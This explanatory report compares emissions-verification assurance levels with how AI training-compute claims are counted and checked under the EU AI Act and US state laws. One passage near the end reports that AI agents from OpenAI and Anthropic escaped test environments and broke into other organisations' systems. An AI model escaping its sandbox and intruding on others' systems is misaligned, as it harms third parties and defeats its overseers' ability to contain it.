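Reasonable assurance requires the verifier to change its plan in more cases than limited assurance does. The verifier must revise its risk assessment and plan whenever new evidence contradicts the original assessment, even if nothing yet suggests that the whole report is materially wrong. A minor discrepancy in the coal records could be enough to require this.

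Once a verifier suspects a material error, both levels require it to investigate with much the same persistence. Limited assurance is weaker because the duty to investigate starts only when the verifier notices a problem, and lighter checks give it fewer chances to notice one.

### A gas meter that reads 12% low

Consider a glassworks, which burns gas for most of its heat. It reports emissions of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which 60,000 tonnes comes from gas that passes through one meter. The meter has read 12% low all year, so it recorded 88 units for every 100 that flowed through it:

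true gas emissions = 60,000 / 0.88 ≈ 68,200 tonnes

true total = 68,200 + 40,000 = 108,200 tonnes

The report leaves out about 8,200 tonnes, well above a 5% tolerance of 5,000 tonnes. In the EU ETS, at the invented price of €70 per allowance, the glassworks would save about €573,000. Each €10 rise or fall in the price changes that amount by about €82,000.

A limited assurance verifier might begin by asking how often the company calibrates the meter. The manager answers that a contractor does it every year, as the schedule requires. The verifier then compares emissions with output. The glassworks made 200,000 tonnes of glass this year. At last year's rate of 0.541 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of glass, it would have emitted about 108,200 tonnes. The reported total is 7.6% lower.

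This comparison is accurate only to within 10%, because the product mix and the furnace's condition change from year to year, so the verifier would accept any total between about 97,400 and 119,000 tonnes. The reported figure falls inside that range, so the verifier does no further work on it. The meter would have to read almost 16% low before this comparison led the verifier to question the figure.

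The comparison is weak partly because it combines the faulty figure with 40,000 tonnes of correctly measured emissions. If the verifier checked gas alone, it would expect about 68,200 tonnes and find 60,000. That 12% gap exceeds the same 10% tolerance, which is enough to prompt a question. A limited assurance verifier could make this comparison, but the standards do not require it to break the data down that far.

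Even a very precise comparison of emissions per tonne with last year's won't reveal a faulty meter if the meter was already faulty last year, because both figures would be too low and would agree. To find the error, the verifier needs evidence that does not come from the meter.

One such source is the gas supplier. A reasonable assurance verifier who reconciles the glassworks' gas records with the supplier's invoices finds that the glassworks paid for about 14% more gas than its meter recorded. ISAE 3410 notes that invoice quantities can be particularly useful when staff enter them under the same controls as the company's payments. The company wants those quantities to be right so that it does not pay for gas it never received.

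Invoices can reveal a faulty meter only if the supplier measures the gas with a different one. If the supplier bills from the faulty meter, the invoices and the emissions report will agree, but both will be wrong. The verifier then has to examine the meter. ISAE 3410 uses nearly the same example to contrast the two levels. A verifier giving limited assurance may ask how often the company calibrates its equipment, while one giving reasonable assurance may examine the calibration records or test the equipment independently.

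Suppose the records show that the contractor missed the last two visits. Then the manager described the schedule honestly, but nobody had followed it. If the meter passed its last check and became inaccurate the following week, the calibration records would not reveal the problem, and the verifier would need an independent test or a separate measurement of the gas to find it.

Some limited assurance verifiers would find this error, since checking twelve invoices takes little time and the standards allow it. But a verifier can meet the requirements for limited assurance without looking at the invoices or the calibration records. For reasonable assurance, the verifier must at least use an analytical procedure precise enough to reveal a 5,000-tonne error in the gas figure, or test the entries behind that figure.

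### What emissions trading adds

Under the EU ETS rules as they stood in January 2021, a verifier must meet requirements beyond those for reasonable assurance in ISAE 3410. The European Commission adopted further changes in June 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/… amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2025).

Before the glassworks reports any emissions, the authority must approve its monitoring plan, which sets out how it will measure them. The verifier checks that the company followed the plan. If the company broke the EU's monitoring rules, the verifier must report this even if the approved plan allowed it.

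The European Commission's regulation always requires the verifier to plan tests of the company's controls and check that those controls are effective. Under ISAE 3410, a verifier can avoid such tests by gathering enough evidence in other ways. The Commission's regulation also requires the verifier to follow the data from the original measurements to the final report, and its methods for testing the data include cross-checks against outside sources. For the glassworks, an obvious source is the gas supplier. For an airline, the verifier compares fuel use with fuel purchases and checks the list of flights against air traffic data from bodies such as Eurocontrol.

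The verifier uses analytical procedures at three stages. Before the detailed work, the verifier compares totals to understand the data. During that work, the verifier examines totals and underlying figures to find errors. Afterwards, the verifier checks the totals again to make sure the company corrected those errors properly. If a figure looks wrong, the verifier always needs evidence to support the company's explanation.

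According to the European Commission's guide for companies, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), the glassworks must give the verifier any information the verifier considers relevant, including fuel slips and calibration records. Where the rules require a company to show that its measurements fall within set uncertainty limits, the verifier must also confirm that the information used to calculate the uncertainty is valid. A verifier who never examined the gas meter would find it hard to meet these requirements.

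A verifier must normally visit the site. For an installation that emits more than 25,000 tonnes a year, the company needs the authority's approval to skip the visit. Even with approval, the verifier must visit if it later finds that the risks are higher than it first thought. If circumstances beyond anyone's control prevent a physical visit, the verifier may inspect the site remotely with the authority's agreement.

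Several rules protect the verifier from pressure to cut the work short. The contract must let it charge for extra time if it finds errors or if the company's data is more complicated than expected. Otherwise, a verifier on a fixed fee would lose money by investigating a suspicious meter reading. The lead auditor must also take a three-year break after checking the same installation for five years in a row.

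Companies also have less room to leave errors uncorrected in the EU ETS than under ISAE 3410. Under ISAE 3410, the verifier asks the company to correct the misstatements the verifier has found. The company can refuse, and the verifier considers the company's reasons when forming its conclusion. In the EU ETS, the company must correct the misstatements, and the verifier reports any that remain.

If the verifier cannot call the report satisfactory, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. Under the earlier version of the rules, described in the European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), the authority also had to do this if a spot check showed that the verification had not followed the rules. A company therefore gains little from choosing a careless verifier if the authority finds out.

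### When the company's controls do not work

Under ISO 14064-3, the verifier can do less work for limited assurance because it assumes the company's controls are reliable. It expects the company either to have fairly strict control over its data or to have emissions that are hard to get wrong. A single office that uses only electricity is probably an example of the second, since it has little more than a year's electricity bills to add up.

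Either yearly calibration or a monthly comparison with the invoices, done properly, would have kept the glassworks' meter from reading 12% low for a whole year. The limited assurance verifier assumed that both controls worked, heard the same from the manager, and had no duty to check. Its lighter work therefore gave the least protection at this plant, which needed more because its controls had failed.

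A verifier can respond to weak controls only if it discovers them. ISAE 3410 then suggests larger samples, visits to more sites and more evidence from checks other than tests of controls. These steps bring a limited engagement, and its cost, closer to a reasonable one. If the records are bad enough, the verifier may conclude that it cannot support a clean opinion.

In its guidance, ISO describes limited assurance as a cost-effective way to check the reports that fall between more significant ones. A programme might require reasonable assurance every five years and allow limited assurance in the years between. ISO generally advises against starting a programme with limited assurance, because the verifier first needs to examine the company's controls thoroughly and assess how well it manages its data.

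This arrangement can still miss an error that begins after the year of reasonable assurance. Suppose the glassworks gets reasonable assurance on its report for 2026 and limited assurance for the next four years, and its meter goes wrong in January 2027. If output stays the same and the error goes undetected, the company will leave out about 32,700 tonnes by the end of 2030. The year-on-year comparison is least helpful after the first year of the error, because both figures are then wrong. A verifier that relied on its 2026 findings about the controls would also be relying on outdated facts.

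The EU's corporate reporting rules require only limited assurance, and California plans to start with it, although ISO recommends a different order. Some companies might not have good enough records to obtain reasonable assurance in the first year.

ISO's order is nevertheless safer for the people who rely on the figures. A company reporting for the first time is the most likely to have untested controls, and limited assurance does not require anyone to test them. This argument is strong, though it rests on reasoning rather than measured error rates.

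## What the two opinions tell a reader

People who rely on an emissions report rarely see the verifier's files, so they have to use the wording of a short signed statement to judge how far to trust the reported emissions figure.

### The two conclusions

ISAE 3410 includes a model statement for each level of assurance. In the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a verifier giving reasonable assurance writes that, in its opinion, the emissions report "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the criteria. A verifier giving limited assurance writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report is not prepared that way.

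The reasonable assurance opinion is a positive statement about the emissions report, so if someone finds a material error a year later, the opinion was wrong, even if the verifier did everything the standard requires. The limited assurance conclusion may still be literally true, because it is a negative statement about what the verifier noticed.

With limited assurance, the verifier must also warn readers that the level is "substantially lower than the assurance that would have been obtained" from a reasonable assurance engagement. This warning is blunter than the standard's own description of the level, which uses "lower" without "substantially".

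| Part of the verifier's statement | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the level | Names the level |
| Term for the result in the model | Opinion | Limited assurance conclusion |
| Main sentence | The emissions report is materially right | The verifier noticed nothing to suggest that it is materially wrong |
| Description of the checks | Brief and mostly standard | Usually longer and specific to the company |
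| Warning about the level | None | Compulsory |

At both levels, the verifier must identify the criteria and point out that any measurement of greenhouse gases is uncertain. If the conclusion leaves out part of the emissions report, the verifier must also name that part and state that it did no work on it. For example, a positive opinion that covers only emissions from a company's chimneys and purchased electricity gives no assurance about its suppliers' emissions.

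### What a clean limited opinion leaves open

The limited assurance verifier who missed the glassworks' faulty gas meter can still give an accurate clean opinion, because nobody checked the meter and the missing 8,200 tonnes never came to the verifier's attention.

Verifiers have met similar gaps in practice. Bolechowsky's *GHG Emission Verification in Alberta* describes checks of power plants and refineries when the Canadian province required limited assurance. Outside companies owned some of the fuel meters, and it was unclear who was responsible for calibrating them. The sites could not readily produce calibration reports during the visits.

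A clean limited opinion is still worth something, and the invented numbers from the first section show roughly how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the report is materially wrong before verification. The limited assurance verifier catches one such error in three, and the reasonable assurance verifier catches five in six. If neither ever rejects a correct report, then:

chance of error after a clean opinion = missed errors / (missed errors + correct reports)

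limited: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 22%

reasonable: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 7%

A clean limited opinion lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a material error from 30% to 22%. If the company's controls do not work at all, that chance is 60% before verification, 50% after a clean limited opinion, and 20% after a clean reasonable one.

These figures assume that companies leave errors uncorrected and accept a bad opinion. If companies fix everything the verifier finds, every report gets a clean opinion, and the first pair of figures becomes 20% and 5%. In both cases, the reader of a limited opinion relies mostly on the company.

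### Opinions that are not clean

Accountants call a clean conclusion unmodified. There are three kinds of modified conclusion:

- qualified: the report is acceptable except for a stated problem
- adverse: the report as a whole is materially wrong
- disclaimed: the verifier gives no conclusion, usually because it could not get the evidence

If the glassworks' verifier finds the faulty meter and the company refuses to correct the total, the verifier could qualify its conclusion and explain the problem with the gas figure. Since gas accounts for most of the emissions, the verifier might instead decide that the error undermines the whole report and give an adverse conclusion.

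An adverse conclusion means much the same at either level. Under ISAE 3000, the general standard, a limited assurance verifier that finds an error serious enough for an adverse conclusion states directly that the report is wrong. It does not need the negative form, because it has evidence of a problem. Disclaimers also read alike at both levels, so the choice of level matters most when the opinion is clean.

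A verifier may have to disclaim a conclusion even when the records look good. At both levels of assurance, ISAE 3410 requires managers to confirm in writing that they have met their responsibility for the report and given the verifier all relevant information. If they refuse, or if the verifier seriously doubts their integrity, the verifier must disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

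An error in last year's figures can also affect the verifier's conclusion. If the glassworks prints its 2025 total beside its 2026 total and the conclusion covers both, a material error left in the 2025 total leads to a qualified or adverse conclusion. If the conclusion covers only 2026, the verifier describes the error in a separate paragraph and can still give a clean conclusion.

The EU ETS uses different labels. Its verifiers fill in a standard form, and the European Commission tells them not to alter the wording of the opinion. They choose one of three results: "verified as satisfactory", "verified as satisfactory but with comments" or "not verified".

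| Situation | Under ISAE 3410 | In the EU ETS |
|---|---|---|
| No material error, nothing outstanding | Unmodified | Satisfactory |
| Only minor errors or breaches remain | Unmodified | Satisfactory, with comments if the verifier wants to highlight them |
| Material error confined to one part | Qualified | Not verified |
| Material error that undermines the whole report | Adverse | Not verified |
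| Not enough evidence | Qualified or disclaimed, depending on how much of the report it affects | Not verified |

The EU has no equivalent of a qualified conclusion. This makes sense because the operator has to surrender allowances for one total. An opinion that the total is right except for the gas would not establish how many allowances the glassworks owes. When a report is not verified, the verifier is not allowed to approve the figure in the EU's registry, and the authority's estimate replaces it.

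Poor calibration can lead to more than one of these results, depending on what the verifier can establish about its effect on the total. The Commission's guidance gives it as an example of something to mention in the comments when the verifier is satisfied that the data are still materially right. The guidance also gives missing calibration as a reason for "not verified" when it leaves the verifier unsure whether the data are right.

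EU verifiers also have to list minor errors, breaches of the monitoring plan and recommended improvements in an annex. ISAE 3410's guidance instead suggests putting recommendations in a private letter to management, because readers could mistake them for doubts about the figure. If the verifier was satisfied with the total, a reader of the glassworks' corporate report might therefore never learn that a contractor missed two calibration visits.

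The EU form also includes details that help the authority judge how thorough the work was, such as the number of days the verifier spent on site and the materiality level it used. One statement on the form is in the negative form: the verifier confirms that it found no breach of the general principles of monitoring. The verifier does not have to check every part of the monitoring plan against those principles.

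### How readers could confuse the levels

A casual reader may mistake the longer description of checks in a limited assurance report for a sign of more thorough work than in a reasonable assurance report. ISAE 3410 calls for more detail in limited assurance reports because the conclusion makes little sense unless readers know what the verifier did. A reasonable assurance report can describe the checks briefly because a clean opinion already implies that the verifier gathered enough evidence.

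The guidance is meant to prevent this. Verifiers must not exaggerate their checks or imply that they have given reasonable assurance. They may also list what they did not do, but they don't have to. In the model statement, the verifier says it did not test the data behind the company's estimates or whether particular controls worked. In the glassworks' case, a reader would learn much more from a line like that than from the general warning.

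Another weakness of the compulsory warning is that it is the same for every limited engagement. Alberta Environment and Sustainable Resource Development, which ran the province's scheme, consulted people about moving to reasonable assurance. In its replies, *Consolidated Comments* (2013), it acknowledged that verifiers' work varied widely. Some firms had done a limited review, while others had done work closer to reasonable assurance. One respondent recalled hearing in the department's webinar that many verifiers had worked to a higher level than limited but still reported a limited conclusion. Readers could not easily tell from those conclusions which kind of work the verifier had done.

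Bolechowsky reports that Alberta's regulator noticed confusion in the first year over which level verifiers were working to, and that engineers and accountants had different ideas of verification. If people paid to apply a level were unsure what it meant, an investor who reads one such statement a year could easily be unsure too. However, Alberta's verifiers were new to the work, so their confusion may be weak evidence about experienced readers.

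### Why errors are hard to compare

Reasonable assurance should find more errors than limited assurance, since it includes all the same checks and more. The difference is difficult to measure because the company usually corrects any errors the verifier finds before the report is published, so readers see only the corrected total. Errors the verifier misses may never be found.

Comparing companies that chose different levels raises another problem, because those with better records may be more willing to pay for the deeper check. Suppose 120 companies with good records choose reasonable assurance and 120 with poorer records choose limited assurance. The table uses invented error rates of 10% for the first group and 30% for the second, with the same detection rates as before.

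| | Good records, reasonable assurance | Poorer records, limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports with a material error | 12 | 36 |
| Errors the verifiers find | 10 | 12 |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 24 |

Limited assurance is a far weaker check in this example, but a researcher who counted corrections would conclude that it finds slightly more errors. Counting the errors that remain would correctly rank reasonable assurance as the stronger check, but would exaggerate the difference. The second group has twelve times as many errors left as the first. With limited assurance, the first group would have had 8 errors left instead of 2, so the deeper check explains a factor of four. The first group's better records explain the other factor of three.

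Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A lender that distrusts a company's figures may require reasonable assurance, and the deeper check will then find many errors because the records were already bad.

Restatements, in which a company corrects a figure it has already published, are ambiguous too. Suppose the glassworks has limited assurance in 2026 and reasonable assurance in 2027. The second check reveals the faulty meter, and the company restates its 2026 total. A study that sorted restatements by the year of the correction would link this one to reasonable assurance, even though the error was missed under limited assurance. Sorting by the year of the original figure avoids that mistake but still misses errors that nobody finds.

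### Alberta's change of level

Alberta changed the level of assurance for everyone at once, which avoids the selection problem. From July 2007, the province required facilities that emitted more than 100,000 tonnes a year to reduce their emissions per unit of production, in most cases by 12%. A facility that missed its target could pay $15 into a fund for each excess tonne. It could also use credits from facilities that had beaten their targets, or buy offsets, which are emission reductions from projects outside the scheme, such as those on farms.

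Alberta began with limited assurance even though money depended on the reported tonnes, as in the EU ETS. Bolechowsky writes that reasonable assurance would have suited figures behind tradable reductions, but that the province considered the quality it expected from companies' 2003–2005 data. Alberta Environment and Sustainable Resource Development's *Technical Guidance for Greenhouse Gas Verification at Reasonable Level Assurance* (2013) gives a similar reason, that measurement and verification were both at an early stage. The department required reasonable assurance from 1 January 2012.

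Alberta set its own rules outside the EU and, like the EU, came to require reasonable assurance for emissions figures with a price per tonne. This makes Alberta useful evidence on what determines the required level. Like California, it allowed a few years of lighter checks first.

Alberta's experience shows less clearly whether reasonable assurance found more errors. In the first year under limited assurance, according to Bolechowsky, some verifiers signed off reports that did not meet basic legal requirements or that used unapproved methods, and some slipped into acting as the facility's consultant or advocate. Some reports used a different baseline from the one the department had approved.

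But a competent verifier could have caught many of these problems at the limited level. A verifier only has to compare two documents to notice the wrong baseline. The first year's problems reflect inexperienced or careless verifiers more than limited assurance itself.

The department also had about 10% of facilities verified a second time each year, and it had tried out audits at the reasonable level before the change. Comparing those audits with the original limited opinions would come closest to a direct test, because two verifiers would have checked the same report. But with about 100 facilities in the scheme, 10% is only about ten a year. If 20% of reports still contained a material error after limited assurance, ten randomly chosen audits would have an 11% chance of including none of those reports (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The selection was also not entirely random, because the department included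 facilities where its own review had already found problems. This would make limited assurance look worse than it was.

Other changes came at about the same time as the new level. From the same date in 2012, the province stopped giving offset credits for past reductions, according to Osler's *Changes To Alberta's Offset Credit Regime* (2011). The department published its detailed guidance for verifiers only in January 2013, about two months before reports on 2012 were due, and several respondents complained that this was too late. Any of these changes could have caused a rise or fall in errors after 2012.

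The province's Auditor General audited the scheme over more than a decade, examining whether the department ran it properly. The audits show which problems persisted after the change, but they do not measure how many errors verifiers found at each level of assurance.

Before the change, the Auditor General of Alberta (2011) called progress on the use of offsets unsatisfactory and repeated a recommendation for clearer guidance to facilities, verifiers and project developers. Scientific American reported that the auditors could not confirm any of the agricultural credits they checked. Limited assurance applied at the time, but the magazine also reported that no standards existed for verifying such credits, which would have made them hard to confirm at any level of assurance.

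The department's engineers review facilities' reports together with the verifiers' reports and recommend which ones to verify again. By 2014 the department had strengthened this process as the auditors had asked, according to the Auditor General of Alberta's *Environment and Sustainable Resource Development—Climate Change Follow-up* (2014). A year later, the Auditor General of Alberta (2015) found that two of five earlier recommendations were still outstanding, and that weaknesses remained in the department's checks on emissions from oil sands waste ponds.

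The problem with farm offsets lasted longest. Farmers earned these offsets by disturbing the soil less, which keeps more carbon in it. Offsets created from 2012 onward needed reasonable assurance. But the Auditor General of Alberta's *Regulating Large Industrial Facilities Followup* (2020), based on fieldwork from 2019, found that the department still lacked assurance that the farm offsets were valid. Facilities had paid $230 million for 14 million tonnes of them since 2007. The province had already decided to end this type of offset after 2021.

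The auditors did not find that the offsets were invalid, and some of the 14 million tonnes dated from before the change. Still, seven years of reasonable assurance had not resolved the doubt. The auditors treated the problem as a failure to give verifiers and project developers clear enough guidance, and more thorough checking cannot make up for that failure.

Gas meters raised a similar difficulty. One respondent to Alberta's consultation pointed out that the province's guidance did not cover meter calibration, and that manufacturers often specify no minimum frequency. The department replied that verifiers should follow the industry's own regulations or, if there were none, judge whether the problem was material. Without such regulations, a verifier could examine every calibration record and still have no rule for deciding whether the last check was too long ago.

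## Compute claims and the thresholds they are measured against

To check a compute claim, a verifier needs criteria for which operations to count and how to count them. The most detailed criteria so far come from the EU, whose AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task (the models behind chatbots are an example). California and New York have also written compute thresholds into law.

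### The EU limit

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Systemic risk means a danger that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. A developer running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed would reach this threshold in about 23 days.

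*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defends compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before release and it roughly tracks what a model can do. The study adds that this link has weakened, partly because newer models gain some of their ability from extra computation while answering questions.

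A developer whose model exceeds the limit must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The European Commission lists these duties in addition to those for all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

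The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that the model will reach it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, so the first figure the Commission receives may be a forecast. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it.

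A developer that stays under the limit doesn't have to notify anyone, so it may make its compute claim only by not notifying. A cement maker in the EU ETS, by contrast, reports its emissions every year, however low they are. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources they used, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But open-source developers can be exempt if their model does not pose systemic risk, so being under the limit can remove their duty to keep the documents that would support the claim.

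A model above the limit is presumed to be among the most capable, but its developer can argue that it is not. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk. If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can fine it, and the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the limit.

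Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments came into force on 27 July and rolled back nothing that already applied. The 10²⁵ threshold had applied since August 2025, so it still stands, though the European Commission can change it by a further legal act. The Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, predate the amendments.

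### The state limits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore triggers the EU's extra duties but falls outside both state laws.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, describes the California, Illinois and New York laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

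New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any developer of a model above the limit must then publish a transparency report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

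California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not deal separately with synthetic data, failed experiments or merged models. A verifier checking a claim against the California threshold would therefore have to settle many questions that the EU guidelines at least address.

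### What the EU guidelines count

The guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods change quickly, so it gives examples instead.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters, in the main run or in later fine-tuning | Yes |
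| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn from them | No |
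| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer discards the results | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are called weights. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, called the parent.

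Some of these exclusions can be large. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent model and then 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model's total excludes the parent's training, so the total is well under the limit even though much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training. However, the compute used to generate private training examples with the parent seems to count under the rule on synthetic data.

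Discarded data is harder to classify. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, but if it decides the method has failed and throws them all away, it can count none. If it keeps two, it could classify the other 98 as discarded data, which counts, or classify most of the work as a failed experiment, which does not. A verifier would need to know why the developer generated each batch, and can't learn that from chip logs alone.

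A developer can also reduce its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other material on the internet. If generating a dataset took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, publishing it appears to remove that amount from the total without changing the model. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become public.

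### Two ways to calculate the total

The guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training compute, and describe two common methods.

An architecture-based estimate starts from the design of the model. For many large language models, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

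One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

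The Commission applies this formula to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines round this to 10²³, and the Commission generally treats a model above that level as general-purpose if it generates text, speech, images or video.

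### Why the two methods can disagree

Both methods should give the same total for the same training run, but they can easily differ by a factor of two. A wrong estimate of utilisation is enough to cause that difference. If the A100s in the example actually ran at 25% of their peak speed, the correct total would be half the Commission's figure.

Another of the guidelines' own examples shows how far apart the methods could be. It is a language model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission again assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the architecture-based formula to give the same answer, the developer would have had to train the model on about 108 trillion tokens:

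(6.5 × 10²³) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.08 × 10¹⁴

The guidelines don't give this model's token count, but none of the other language models in the Commission's list used more than 36 trillion tokens. At 36 trillion, the architecture-based estimate would be about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the hardware-based one, so the hardware figure looks high. The chips may have run well below 50% utilisation, or the chip-hours may include other work, such as running a larger model to produce training data.

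Using the wrong peak speed can also cause a twofold error. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second for numbers stored in 16 bits, and about twice that for numbers stored in 8 bits. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the format. A developer that trained in 8 bits and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but used the 16-bit peak in the formula, would report about half the true total.

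Repeated calculations have a smaller effect. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to about eight. The guidelines exclude the extra two, but a hardware-based estimate includes them unless the developer subtracts them.

The architecture-based formula can overstate compute because it assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Putting all 400 billion into the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU limit. Using only the 40 billion gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the limit. The guidelines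 restrict this formula to some dense models. For other models, they give a more general formula that multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

Long texts cause an error in the other direction. A language model compares each token with earlier ones, and the formula leaves out most of this work. The guidelines treat the omission as negligible if the model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it takes in at once. Any large model meets that condition. But the condition in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite, uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and it is far smaller. For a model with a width of 8,192 that trains on texts of 131,072 tokens, the omitted work is about 1.3 times the work the formula counts. Developers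 usually train on texts that long for only part of the run, so the effect on the total is smaller.

Erben and colleagues also cite complex architectures as a difficulty and call for standard measurement methods. They suggest comparing the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates as one way to check a claim, but this works only if the two are independent. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing an architecture-based estimate by the amount of computation the chips could have done at full speed. A hardware-based estimate that uses this utilisation figure will automatically match the architecture-based one, even if both are wrong.

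### The 30% margin

Developers can use any method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure "in the providers' best judgement". If a developer reports 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training has finished. It also expects developers to document their assumptions, method and the uncertainty in the result.

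The 30% margin is much wider than the 2% or 5% materiality level in the EU ETS. Unlike materiality, which depends on the actual error, it also depends on what the developer believed. A developer whose estimate turns out to be 40% too low could still have followed the guidelines if it honestly and reasonably judged the error to be under 30%. A verifier would therefore have to decide whether to check the estimate or the judgement behind it. The margin matters most when a legal threshold falls within it.

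A factor-of-two difference is far outside the 30% margin. If the two methods give 1 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same run, the margin around the first estimate extends up to only 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the margin around the second extends down to only 1.4 × 10²⁵. The developer therefore cannot accept both estimates and has to find out which one is wrong.

### Who checks the figure

The EU guidelines do not require anyone outside the company to check a compute figure. The developer estimates the total, decides whether the estimate is accurate enough and, if the total is over the threshold, sends it to the Commission. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute.

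SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require an independent check of the figure either. A proposed successor to New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), but an audit of a company's safety practices would not necessarily cover its count of operations.

The Commission can still investigate a figure itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information is the most useful for checking a compute claim, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but not how many operations were used to train it.

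So far, none of the Commission's reported requests under these powers has concerned a compute total. Its first requests, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Formal investigations into those incidents could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

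New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November. An attorney general can ordinarily demand documents in an investigation, but must first suspect a violation. The unit might have little reason to investigate a developer that never registered because it put its total compute below 10²⁶ operations.

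### How the criteria compare with those for emissions

| | EU ETS emissions | Training compute under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the counting rules | Binding | Not binding, though the Commission will enforce the Act on this basis |
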